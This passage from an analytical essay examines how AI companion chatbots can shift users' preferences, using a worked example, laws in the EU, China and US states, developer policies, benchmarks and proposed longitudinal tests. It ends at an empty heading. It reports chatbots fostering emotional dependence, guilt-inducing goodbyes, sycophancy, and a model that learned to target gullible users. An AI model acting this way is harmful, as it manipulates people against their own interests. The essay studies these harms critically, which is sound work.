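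Withdrawing a product changes people's payoffs, and how much they lose depends on what they have come to want, as Ana's numbers from before and after months of use show.

| | Before the attachment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Evening with friends | 6 | 3 |
| Evening with the chatbot | 4 | 5 |
| Loss if the chatbot disappears | 0 | 2 |
| Most she would pay to keep it for an evening | 0 | 2 |

At the start, she would hardly have noticed if the chatbot had vanished, because she was going out anyway. Once she is attached, losing it would leave her worse off by 2 an evening by her new values, and the operator could charge her nearly that much to keep it. The change in her preferences has given the operator bargaining power, because the threat of losing the chatbot only works if she is attached to it. A company could profit from this even if it never planned the attachment.

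By Ana's old values, losing the chatbot would make her better off, because she would go out and have an evening worth 6 instead of one worth 4. On that view, retiring a companion frees its users, and the loss of 2 in the table only reflects the earlier change in her values. But the table omits grief, which hurts whichever values are the right ones. Ana may also find that friends she neglected for a year no longer call.

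This gives a company that has encouraged attachment a stronger reason to handle a model's retirement well, though it doesn't oblige the company to keep the model forever. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) finds that one theme of posts in the #keep4o movement was how the company managed the change, including how much notice users got and whether a replacement was ready.

People who join a campaign are likely to be more attached than most, and some had other complaints. One comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* was about the new model's poor reasoning. The posts are good evidence that some users grieved, but not of how many. De Freitas and colleagues mention similar reactions when Replika removed its erotic role-play, which suggests that altering a companion can hurt users even if the app survives. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cautions that the consequences may vary with the kind of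 relationship and how the disruption happens.

### Whether shaping feelings is a harm of its own

Guilt, fondness and grief occur in all these cases, so classifying the harms by feeling might seem better. Ifländer and colleagues propose the term "affective safety" for risks that would not exist, or would be very different, if people had no emotional lives. They define an affective harm as an effect on someone's emotions that damages her wellbeing, her control over her emotional life or her ability to act as herself, whether or not she sees it as harmful.

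The type closest to preference manipulation is what Ifländer and colleagues call affective self-alienation, in which a person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect a system's influence instead of her own history of caring about things. For instance, messages from friends used to cheer Ana up, but after a year of using a chatbot they feel like a chore, and the chatbot's notifications cheer her up instead. The researchers compare this to adaptive preferences but say that here the system reshapes the feelings themselves, not just her options or beliefs. They also distinguish it from excessive use. Two people could each spend an hour a day on an app, and only one of them might change in this way.

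If preferences include emotional reactions, as Franklin and colleagues define them, self-alienation is a kind of preference change, not a third category beside preferences and payoffs. Hayek's reply to Galbraith also applies here. Other people shaped Ana's earlier feelings, so calling those feelings "her own" doesn't explain why the chatbot's influence is worse.

Ifländer and colleagues also argue that emotions affect what people notice as well as what they want. If Ana no longer feels a pang when her friends meet without her, she may not notice that she has stopped seeing them. Asking her to reflect on the change would then be a poor test, because the loss wouldn't come to mind. The argument is theoretical, but researchers could check it by asking companion users over several months what they had noticed about the people around them.

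Other affective harms have little to do with preferences. The guilt a farewell message produces is a cost of leaving, so the message manipulates payoffs through a feeling. A system that keeps misreading the emotions of one social group may harm its members without influencing their choices. "Affective" describes the part of a person's life that is harmed, while "preference" and "payoff" describe how an influence changes her behavior, so a single message can both cause affective harm and manipulate preferences or payoffs.

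Ifländer and colleagues also count harm to people who never use the system. When Ana stays in, her friends lose an evening with her, and neither her old values nor her new ones include that loss.

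## Which of the two harms laws and safety policies cover

Laws on manipulation by AI mostly protect people's behaviour and decisions. Rules for companion chatbots come closer to protecting what people want, because several restrict designs that make users emotionally dependent. However, these rules mainly protect children. AI developers' safety policies deal mostly with beliefs and behaviour.

To see the differences, suppose a companion chatbot never lies to Ana, penalizes her for leaving, or asks her to do anything. After a year of pleasant conversation, she values an evening with her friends at 5 instead of 6, and an evening with the chatbot at 4.5 instead of 4. She still goes out, so nobody watching her would notice a change, but another small shift in these values would keep her at home.

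### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Article 5(1)(a), in the EU AI Act's *Chapter II*, is the ban that bears most directly on manipulation. Slightly simplified, it covers a system only if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
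- This leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- Someone suffers significant harm as a result, or is reasonably likely to.

*Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, groups the conditions slightly differently but also treats a system as banned only if it meets all of them.

The lie about Ana's friends is deceptive, leaves her badly informed and keeps her at home when she would have gone out, so whether the ban applies depends only on harm. With the streak penalty, she knows what she will lose and can weigh it correctly, so it's hard to argue that the penalty impairs her ability to make an informed decision. The ban therefore covers belief manipulation much better than it covers open payoff manipulation.

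The same condition may also exclude preference manipulation from the ban. If months of use change Ana's values so much that she stays in, her behaviour has changed, but she may know as much about both evenings as she ever did. The ban is even less likely to cover the honest companion, because Ana hasn't yet made a different decision.

The harm must also be significant, and a single evening worth 4 instead of 6 hardly qualifies. But *Recital 29* of the EU AI Act, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the law, includes harms that accumulate over time. A year of missed evenings, after which her friends no longer call, might therefore count.

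A regulator has to prove that a technique was "purposefully" manipulative, but not that its maker wanted to distort behaviour, because the distortion can be just an effect. *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* (Besliu, 2025) argues that proving purpose is a heavy burden, because the evidence is in internal messages and technical documents that companies are unlikely to volunteer. If a feed has learned to shift its users' tastes because doing so earned more clicks, there may be no messages showing intent.

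Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, but it doesn't require deception or an impaired decision, so it covers payoff manipulation better than the other ban does. For example, a lender's chatbot might offer very poor people cash tonight in exchange for a ruinous loan. The ban could apply even if they fully understood the terms and accepted because they had no better option.

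Loneliness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities. A lawyer could argue that it counts as a social situation, but the recital's examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. Gullibility isn't on the list either, even though a chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings learned to single out users who seemed gullible or dependent on it.

### The proposal to add preferences

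When the European Parliament amended the draft Act in June 2023, its version of the ban also referred only to behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a response by Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, proposed that the Act expressly prohibit systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" people's preferences.

They argue that behaviour and preferences influence each other, so there is reason to cover preferences even in a law concerned only with behaviour. They also argue that a system could distort someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour much later, when it would be difficult to connect the two. The honest companion is an example of this.

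The final text still protects behaviour and doesn't mention preferences. It also covers fewer psychological vulnerabilities than Parliament's version, which included personality traits. The paper proposed going further and covering any fairly stable psychological trait, including suggestibility.

Inserting "or preferences" after "behaviour" would not be enough to cover the honest companion, because the other conditions would remain. The paper partly solves this by defining an informed decision as one that involves comprehension, accurate information, freedom from manipulation and an understanding of the AI system's influence. Ana has accurate information, but she may not realize that the app is changing how she sees her friends, in which case her decisions would not be fully informed under this definition. Covering the companion would still require removing the condition that she takes a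 different decision.

A ban on distorting preferences could be so broad that it covers ordinary advertising and teaching. Perfume advertisements are meant to make people want perfume, and a good piano app makes its pupils want to play. The word "distort" was presumably chosen to exclude such cases, but it implies an undistorted set of preferences to compare with, and there is no agreement on what those would be.

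The paper's treatment of subliminal techniques strengthens the objection. It favours a broad definition that covers influence when a person is likely to remain unaware of how it works or how it affects her values. Most people couldn't explain how a perfume advertisement works on them, and small children are unaware of most of the ways their teachers affect their values. The paper adds a check on whether the technique significantly reduces a person's capacity to guide her actions by her values. That would probably clear the piano app. It helps less when the values themselves have changed, since Ana can still guide her evenings by her new values.

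Defining "purposefully" is another way to narrow the ban. The paper describes a test on which a system aims at an outcome if it had other options, can recognize the outcome, predicts that its action will bring the outcome about, and benefits from it. The test does not consider human intentions. By this test, a feed that plans ten rounds ahead could be aiming at clicks. It is doubtful that the feed could be aiming to change people's tastes, because it may have no way to recognize that they have changed.

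The most practical reply to the objection is to keep the condition of significant harm. The perfume advertisement and the piano app would then stay legal, and under Recital 29 lawful advertising practices already don't count as harmful manipulation in themselves. But a court would have to decide whether a change in someone's wants had harmed her, and the answer depends on whether it uses her old values or her new ones. Courts could avoid that choice where she is worse off by both, for instance because she is deep in debt or has stopped eating. The ban would still not cover Ana's quieter evenings, which may be the right result for an outright prohibition.

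### Companion rules in China and twelve US states

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and address induced emotional dependence. *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* (Sofi, 2026) describes the draft of December 2025, which may differ from the rules now in force. The draft required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, human intervention when a user mentions suicide, and separate consent before a company trains models on emotional conversations. It also barred providers from making dependence a design goal and from obstructing users who want to leave.

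The rule on design goals concerns what users want, and the rule on obstruction concerns how hard it is to leave. The two-hour reminder changes neither. It interrupts a habit and gives Ana a moment to act on what she already wants, so it would help her if she had meant to go out at eight and lost track of time, but would do little if she no longer wanted to go. Even so, Sofi argues that the reminder interferes with how such companies make money, because emotionally responsive AI is most valuable to them when sessions are long and users are dependent.

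The consent rule applies earlier in the process. A chatbot can learn from users' reactions how to keep people using it, and the rule would limit how many of those reactions are available to learn from.

American states have relied more on disclosure. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), Tobey, Carr and Atleson counted twelve state laws on companion chatbots as of September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

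All twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI system and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's, for example, requires the disclosure at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, according to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. Disclosure helps keep users from believing the chatbot is human, but it doesn't necessarily make them less fond of it.

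Ten of the laws, all except New York's and Rhode Island's, add protections for minors that cover both wants and payoffs. They generally require reasonable measures to prevent manipulative engagement, such as offering points or rewards, which are payoffs. They also generally require measures to prevent emotional manipulation and dependency, such as when a companion discourages a child from seeking help from adults. Connecticut's law is stricter and forbids companies from offering minors a companion if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

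An adult in these states gets disclosure, crisis protocols and not much else, so the honest companion could operate freely with adult users.

### New York's list of unsafe features

New York has since gone further with a second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to anyone under 18. Despite the word "companion", the law covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, except those limited to purposes such as customer service. The table groups the twelve features by what they mainly affect.

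| Banned feature | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human, alive or has emotions; deceiving minors about its nature | Beliefs |
| Claiming a relationship with the user or authority over them; other simulated companionship that the attorney general identifies | Beliefs and wants |
| Emotional appeals, or opinions presented as its own | Payoffs, when the appeal causes guilt, and beliefs |
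| Flattery or sycophancy | Beliefs first, then wants |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Wants, by encouraging attachment |
| Using personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago | Wants, and the cost of switching to another chatbot |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or not seeking help | The user's options outside the app |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | Depends on the method |
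| Promoting self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; sexual material | Harmful content, whatever the mechanism |

Under this law, unlike the EU's ban, the attorney general only has to show that the chatbot had one of these features "at any point" in an interaction, not that a child took a different decision or suffered harm. A violation can cost up to $25,000, and a court can order the destruction of an algorithm trained on unlawfully obtained data. Operators have to treat every user as a child until they have used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult, so the law will also protect some adults.

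The law targets guilt-inducing goodbyes, among other things. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. The ban on emotional appeals would cover a companion that claims to exist only for its user. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a companion that answers a goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say, because the companion is appealing to curiosity without claiming feelings or a relationship. This kind of reply kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

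The list also seems to leave out streaks. The attorney general can add features by regulation, but only those that simulate companionship or deceive minors, and a streak counter that resets to zero does neither. So New York's new law is strong on the ways a chatbot can create attachment but weak on ordinary penalties for leaving, and it doesn't require companies to make leaving easy.

Its breadth has drawn criticism that a general ban on distorting preferences would also face. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing the bill, the Business Council objected that the definitions would cover educational and research tools that benefit minors. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum questioned where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Brinsa repeats two of the Forum's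 examples. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" might be encouraging her or illegally flattering her. If a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a chocolate bar the next, the rule on old personal information may prevent the chatbot from warning her.

The allergy example seems the more serious of the two, since the rule could lead to a child's death. It also shows a drawback of banning features instead of outcomes. Memory can make a child more attached to a chatbot, but it can also keep her safe, and a rule about memory affects both. California took a different approach in a chatbot law that its governor signed in September 2026. Developers must assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them, and submit to an independent audit. This lets them keep more useful features, but it relies on somebody knowing how to measure the risk.

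### The EU's proposed rule on dependency

Article 14 of the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, comes closest to regulating wants directly. It would apply to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate interpersonal relations where these are likely to create emotional dependencies (Zarkos, *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, 2026). The proposal was still not law in late November, when the law firm Michael Kyprianou & Co. summarized it in *The EU KIDS Act* (2026).

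If Ana were 14, this rule might well cover the honest companion. It requires only a simulated relationship and a likelihood of dependency, not a lie, a changed decision or significant harm. It also applies to the companion's design, so a regulator could act before she stopped seeing her friends.

Dependency differs slightly from a change in preferences, however. Someone can depend on an AI companion because she has come to want it more than other company, or because losing it would hurt. The two usually occur together, as they did for some users of GPT-4o, but a provider could make the loss less painful without making users want the companion less, for example by giving them plenty of notice before retiring a character.

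Other parts of the proposal deal with payoffs. A chatbot built into a social network, video service or game could not turn on automatically, and minors would have to be able to opt out easily at any time. National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act* lists limits on infinite scroll and reward mechanics among the proposal's design rules, and Zarkos notes that Article 14 extends the proposal's measures against addictive and excessive use to companions. These provisions would probably restrict a streak more than New York's list would.

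The proposal would also bar chatbots, by default, from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations. Minors would then become attached more slowly and face one less obstacle to switching. The proposal makes an exception where safety requires it, which should let a chatbot remember a peanut allergy.

It is hard to tell when attachment has become dependency. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but months of them might lead her to rely on it instead of on other people. Roeingh describes the grey area as a chatbot acting upset when the child leaves, presenting itself as irreplaceable or drawing her away from human relationships. The first mainly makes leaving unpleasant, while the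 last comes closer to changing what she wants.

Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce the agreeable, empathic manner that makes a chatbot feel like a friend. China's draft went further than Article 14 on training.

Regulators still have little evidence to work with. Zarkos describes an experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang in which 284 pairs of adolescents and parents compared a chatbot's replies in a relational style with more transparent ones. The adolescents rated the relational style higher for closeness and trust, and those who preferred it reported more stress and anxiety and had poorer family relationships. This supports the idea that style affects a chatbot's immediate appeal, but it can't establish that the relational style creates dependency or that chatbots caused the stress, since unhappy teenagers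 may be more drawn to warm replies.

Article 14 would not protect adults. Goutbeek (2026), a fellow at the European Policy Centre, considers existing EU regulation of companions insufficient and makes three proposals for another planned law, the Digital Fairness Act.

### Developers' policies and the EU Code of Practice

AI developers also set rules for themselves. Some define capability thresholds at which a company promises stronger safeguards, and others describe how a model should behave.

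Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The honest companion falls well outside this threshold because nobody is misusing it and an evening out is not a high-stakes situation. The threshold also doesn't mention preferences, but the company's researchers counted changes in preference as "belief change" in their experiments, so their measurements might detect some of what the threshold leaves out.

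In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories of catastrophic risk tracked in its *Preparedness Framework*. The company said that persuasion didn't fit the framework's criteria, and that it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

Those criteria require a risk to be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They also require its harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. A gradual change in what people want might be irremediable, if people no longer wished to reverse it, but it would rarely meet that definition of severe. The framework would therefore leave out the honest companion even if it had millions of users.

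OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, comes closer. It tells models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own, and an update in October 2025 discouraged language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. That would apply to a companion that criticized Ana's friends, but one that was just very good company might comply fully.

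Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses wants in the most detail. It limits Claude to legitimate means of influence, such as evidence and sound argument, and rules out bribery and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. These rules cover some payoff manipulation as well as belief manipulation. Under the constitution, Claude should also be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and users' reliance on it should be the kind they would endorse on reflection.

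Reflective endorsement at least addresses preference manipulation, because it depends on what the user wants even when nobody has lied to her or threatened her. But if Ana has come to prefer the chatbot, she may endorse relying on it because of that change. The constitution is also a guide to behaviour and training, and it sets no threshold at which the company must measure whether its users' preferences have shifted.

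Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. This description again omits preferences, and the words "strategic" and "targeting" fit an influence campaign better than a product that people gradually become fond of.

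Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Besliu quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, as saying that the most commercially successful chatbots fall under duties to assess risks to public mental health. A company could conclude from this that it should study how its chatbot affects people's wants over a year of use, but the Code does not require that conclusion.

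## How preference shaping could be tested, and whether it should be its own class

An honest companion that gradually made Ana less interested in her friends would pass most existing tests. Some record how a chatbot replies to a set of prompts, and others search real conversations for signs of harm. Neither kind measures what people want before they start using a system and again after months of use.

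### Benchmarks for manipulation and user agency

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts to bring out six "dark patterns", designs that push users to act against their own intentions. The six are favouring the developer's brand, fostering friendship to keep the user, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarizing it. They gave the prompts to 14 models, and three of those models judged all 9,240 replies.

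On average, 48% of replies contained the pattern the prompt was meant to provoke. The rate was 13% for sycophancy, 79% for changing a text's meaning, and 77% for fostering friendship, the category closest to preference shaping. The friendship rate ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Because the prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour, the rates don't describe ordinary conversations. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

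A high friendship score shows that a chatbot will try to befriend a user who invites it to. No users took part, so the score can't show whether anybody grew attached. In the terms Google DeepMind's researchers use, it measures process harm, not outcome harm. None of the six categories covers a penalty for leaving, so they leave out payoff manipulation almost entirely.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used *HumanAgencyBench* to test 25 models for six behaviours they think support human agency, a person's capacity to shape their own future through their actions. One language model wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour, and another scored each reply by deducting points from ten.

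In the test of one behaviour, Avoid Value Manipulation, the simulated user states an odd value and faces a decision where it conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money. For example, she might want the worse paid of two jobs because the employer's name is a palindrome. A model scores well if it helps her act on that value and badly if it steers her towards the ordinary benefit. The average score was 42%. Developers' scores ranged from 25% for Anthropic to 56% for Meta, although Anthropic's models had the best overall score across the six behaviours.

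Despite the test's name, a low score is poor evidence that a model changes people's values. It means the model resisted or ignored an unusual value in a single reply. A good friend might do the same by asking whether a palindrome is worth the lost salary. An AI companion could get a perfect score by respecting everything Ana wants today while changing what she will want next year.

The benchmark is more useful for comparing versions of a product. In another set of its tests, the user asks the chatbot to take on a role such as romantic partner or financial adviser, and the model scores well by declining and mentioning the danger of dependence. Three Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. The tests take little effort to run, and a drop like that gives a developer an early reason to check whether users have become more attached, though it doesn't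 prove that they have.

### Searching real conversations for distorted values

Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for harm in actual use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), they used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and then for signs that the distortion had happened.

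| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two types were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any type was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

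This three-way division is close to the distinction between beliefs, preferences and behaviour, and it improves on counting manipulative phrases. But the zero for value judgements is weak evidence that chatbots don't change people's values. The classifier could detect a distorted judgement only if the user recognized it and expressed regret in the same conversation. If a chatbot had fully changed what Ana values, she would not regret the change, so the method would miss the most complete cases. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that undetected cases may exist. They also define values as deep principles that guide a person across situations, which would exclude a shift in how she likes to spend her evenings.

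User satisfaction can't serve as a substitute measure. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than the average conversation. Ratings were also above average where users had actually adopted distorted beliefs, but below average where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, probably because those signs often included regret.

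### A test with three measurements

A direct test would follow people over time. Suppose researchers recruit several hundred people like Ana, who have never used a companion app.

Researchers could begin by measuring what each person wants. They could offer a participant, Ana, a series of choices between an evening with friends and an evening with a chatbot plus some money. If she would stay in for slightly more than 2 units of money but not for slightly less, going out is worth about 2 units more to her than staying in. To give her a reason to answer honestly, the researchers would carry out one of her choices, picked at random. This method measures only the gap between the two evenings. Repeating the measurement later can show how far her wants have moved, provided money still matters as much to her, but it can't show whether she is better off.

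The researchers also ask about her meta-preferences, including whether she would like to want company more or less than she does, and whether she would mind if an app changed this without telling her. They have to ask before she uses the app, because it might influence her later answers. They then separate changes she had hoped for, like a piano pupil's, from changes she had objected to in advance. Many people will have no view, and the researchers should report those cases separately instead of counting them as consent.

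Asking people about their preferences can change their answers. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and conclude that eliciting a preference helps to form it. Everyone in the trial should therefore get the same questions, and an extra group could skip the first round of questions to show whether asking early made a difference.

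Recruiting only new users also matters. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports that people who already had AI companions transferred their feelings about those companions to a study chatbot that wasn't designed for companionship. A baseline measurement of these people may already include some of the effect the researchers are looking for.

Next, the researchers randomly assign people to the companion or to a comparison, such as the same chatbot without its affectionate manner. They keep information and payoffs the same in both groups. Nobody has a streak to lose, and everyone reads the same true description of both evenings before each set of choices. After six months, the researchers measure what everyone wants again. They then withdraw both chatbots, wait two months and measure once more. The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

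| Average amount by which going out is preferred | Before | After six months' use | Two months after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion group | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Comparison group | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Difference between groups | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The comparison group also became less keen on going out, perhaps because of winter, so the companion's affectionate manner accounts for a shift of 1.5, not 2. A third of that shift remained two months after the app was gone.

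### What reversal and persistence suggest

If the whole difference had disappeared after withdrawal, the most likely cause would be something that worked only while people had the app, such as its reminders, a passing mood, or a want that fades without regular use. The app could still do harm, because most users never go through a withdrawal, and a want that lasts only as long as the subscription can still take up someone's evenings for years.

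If the difference persists, a change in preferences becomes more plausible, but habits and beliefs can persist too. Ana may reach for her phone at eight every night out of habit, without much wanting to. A choice made a week ahead, away from her sofa, would show whether she still prefers to stay in. If the chatbot once suggested that her friends were bored with her, she may also go on believing it after the chatbot has gone, even if she has read a description that says otherwise. Hearing from her friends would be a better check than the description.

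The last alternative explanation is lasting damage to her social life. Friends she has neglected for six months may have stopped calling, and she may have become awkward in company. She could then want friendship as much as ever but stay in because going out has become worse. To test this, the researchers could offer her an evening with welcoming people. If she turns it down while believing that it would go well, a change in what she wants is the best remaining explanation.

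The closest real experiment to this test shows how easily a lasting effect can be misread. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half for fourteen days and the rest for one, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. The longer break left people 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the shorter one, and they met more people in person. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

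So an effect of the break lasted after it ended, but it may not have involved anyone's preferences. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and during the break some asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A colleague who has helped once may offer again, so the effect could have lasted because people's surroundings had changed, even if what they wanted had not.

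The follow-up also gives a reason not to rely on people's reports of their own habits. Those who had taken the long break reported using AI much less than the others did, but Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in use between the groups among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records.

The experiment didn't measure people before they first used AI, and it included no questions about what they valued. It also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. In the main study, 86% of the long-break group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the short-break group, so the people remaining in the two groups may have differed. A longer test would probably lose more participants. In Guingrich and Graziano's 21-day trial, 73% of those who started were still answering four weeks after it ended. In the year-long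 survey of Character.AI users described earlier, only 37% answered the second time.

### A measure of how far preferences have moved

Kanwal and Tran propose a way to put a number on such shifts. Let *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> stand for a person's preferences at time *t*. The divergence Δ<sub>*t*</sub> is the distance between the preferences expected at that time with the system and those expected under some baseline. They then set two limits:

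- The total, Δ<sub>0</sub> + Δ<sub>1</sub> + … + Δ<sub>*T*</sub>, may not exceed a budget *B*.
- No single Δ<sub>*t*</sub> may exceed a cap *δ*.

Suppose researchers measure Ana's preference for going out every month, and each measurement is 1 point lower than the last. Let *B* be 8 and *δ* be 2. Kanwal and Tran leave these limits open, so the values here are invented. The table compares her path with two possible baselines. In the first, her preference would have stayed the same without the app. In the second, her friends were drifting apart anyway, so her preference would have fallen by half a point a month.

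| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the companion | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | |
| Baseline: no change | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Divergence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Baseline: friends drifting apart | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Divergence | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |

The companion breaks both limits when compared with the first baseline but meets both when compared with the second, although Ana's wants have followed exactly the same path. If a third baseline were a rival app that shifts her wants just as far, the divergence would be zero every month. A company could therefore pass the test by choosing a bad enough competitor as the baseline.

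No baseline is neutral. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, for example, since tutors are supposed to change their pupils. They also accept that having no system is the wrong baseline when someone is already on a course that involves addiction or violence. Researchers could make the choice harder to abuse by choosing baselines before the trial and reporting the result for more than one.

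The measure can still detect a shift early. Ana's wants have shifted by month 1, but she only starts to prefer staying in at month 3, so a record of her evenings would show no change for the first two months.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they are from the baseline at any one time. Ana's wants never move by more than 1 in a month, but their distance from the baseline exceeds a cap of 2 in month 3. A limit on speed would compare the change since the last measurement with the change under the baseline over the same month. The total depends on how long a shift lasts as well as how large it is. If Ana's wants stayed where they were in month 4, each further month would add 4 to the total under the first baseline, so a budget means little unless it covers a fixed period.

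Averages can also hide a shift, because the formula compares expected preferences, which a trial would estimate from group averages. If an app increased half its users' desire for company by 2 and reduced the other half's by 2, the averages would match and the divergence would be zero. The simulated feed that polarized left-wing and right-wing users could pass such a test. Comparing people who started with similar preferences would reveal some of these opposing shifts. The measure is also a distance with no direction, so it can't distinguish the effect of piano lessons from that of a manipulative feed.

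### What simulated users can replace

Simulated users are useful for studying how a system behaves. A developer can create thousands of them, including lonely, gullible or suicidal ones, without putting anyone at risk. A trial with a few hundred real people might include too few vulnerable users to reveal narrow targeting like that in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

Simulated users can't show how real people's wants change. They change either by a rule that the designers wrote or by a language model's guess at how a person would reply. If the designers assume that flattery creates attachment, it will do so in the simulation. A model playing a user for "six months" also doesn't get bored, miss her friends or find that they have stopped calling. HumanAgencyBench uses single messages, but Sturgeon and colleagues expect agency to be affected over many sessions and suggest simulating longer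 exchanges. Longer simulations would test the chatbot's behavior better, but they still wouldn't show how it affects real users.

A sensible approach is to use simulations to find the features and types of user that look most worrying, then test those features on people. If the simulations predicted the human results well for several products, developers could rely more on simulations for the next one.

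### Reasons for a separate class

A harm class is a category that safety evaluators define, measure and report separately. One reason to give preference shaping its own class is that its effects may be too slow for a ten-minute test to detect. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggested that interest in AI companions may grow only with repeated conversations. The odds that someone would choose to say goodbye to the chatbot were also about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the month-long and single-session studies.

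Making preference shaping its own class would at least make it clear when a follow-up is missing. Evaluators could lengthen manipulation tests without a new class, but they have little reason to run a six-month test unless someone has asked them about an outcome that takes that long to appear. Some effects do appear quickly. People given a warmer chatbot saw it as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points on a 100-point scale, and this view had settled after about a week.

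Another reason is that **preferences can change without any false statement**. A search for lies, threats or false urgency would find nothing in the honest companion's messages. If Ana has heard no lies and felt no pressure, she may simply have found something she likes, and the same may well be true of many users. That possibility is a reason not to assume harm, but nobody can check it without measuring how her wants have changed.

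Preference shaping may also need different remedies. A company can correct a lie or delete a streak, but neither would restore Ana's interest in her friends. Developers might have to stop rewarding a model for long conversations, limit how quickly it becomes affectionate, or help users rebuild contacts before they leave. These remedies overlap with existing ones. For example, training a model not to flatter people would reduce both false beliefs and unwanted attachment. So the argument for a separate class is strongest for changes that remain after the company has corrected the lies and removed the penalties for leaving, which are the changes the withdrawal test is meant to detect.

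### Reasons against a separate class

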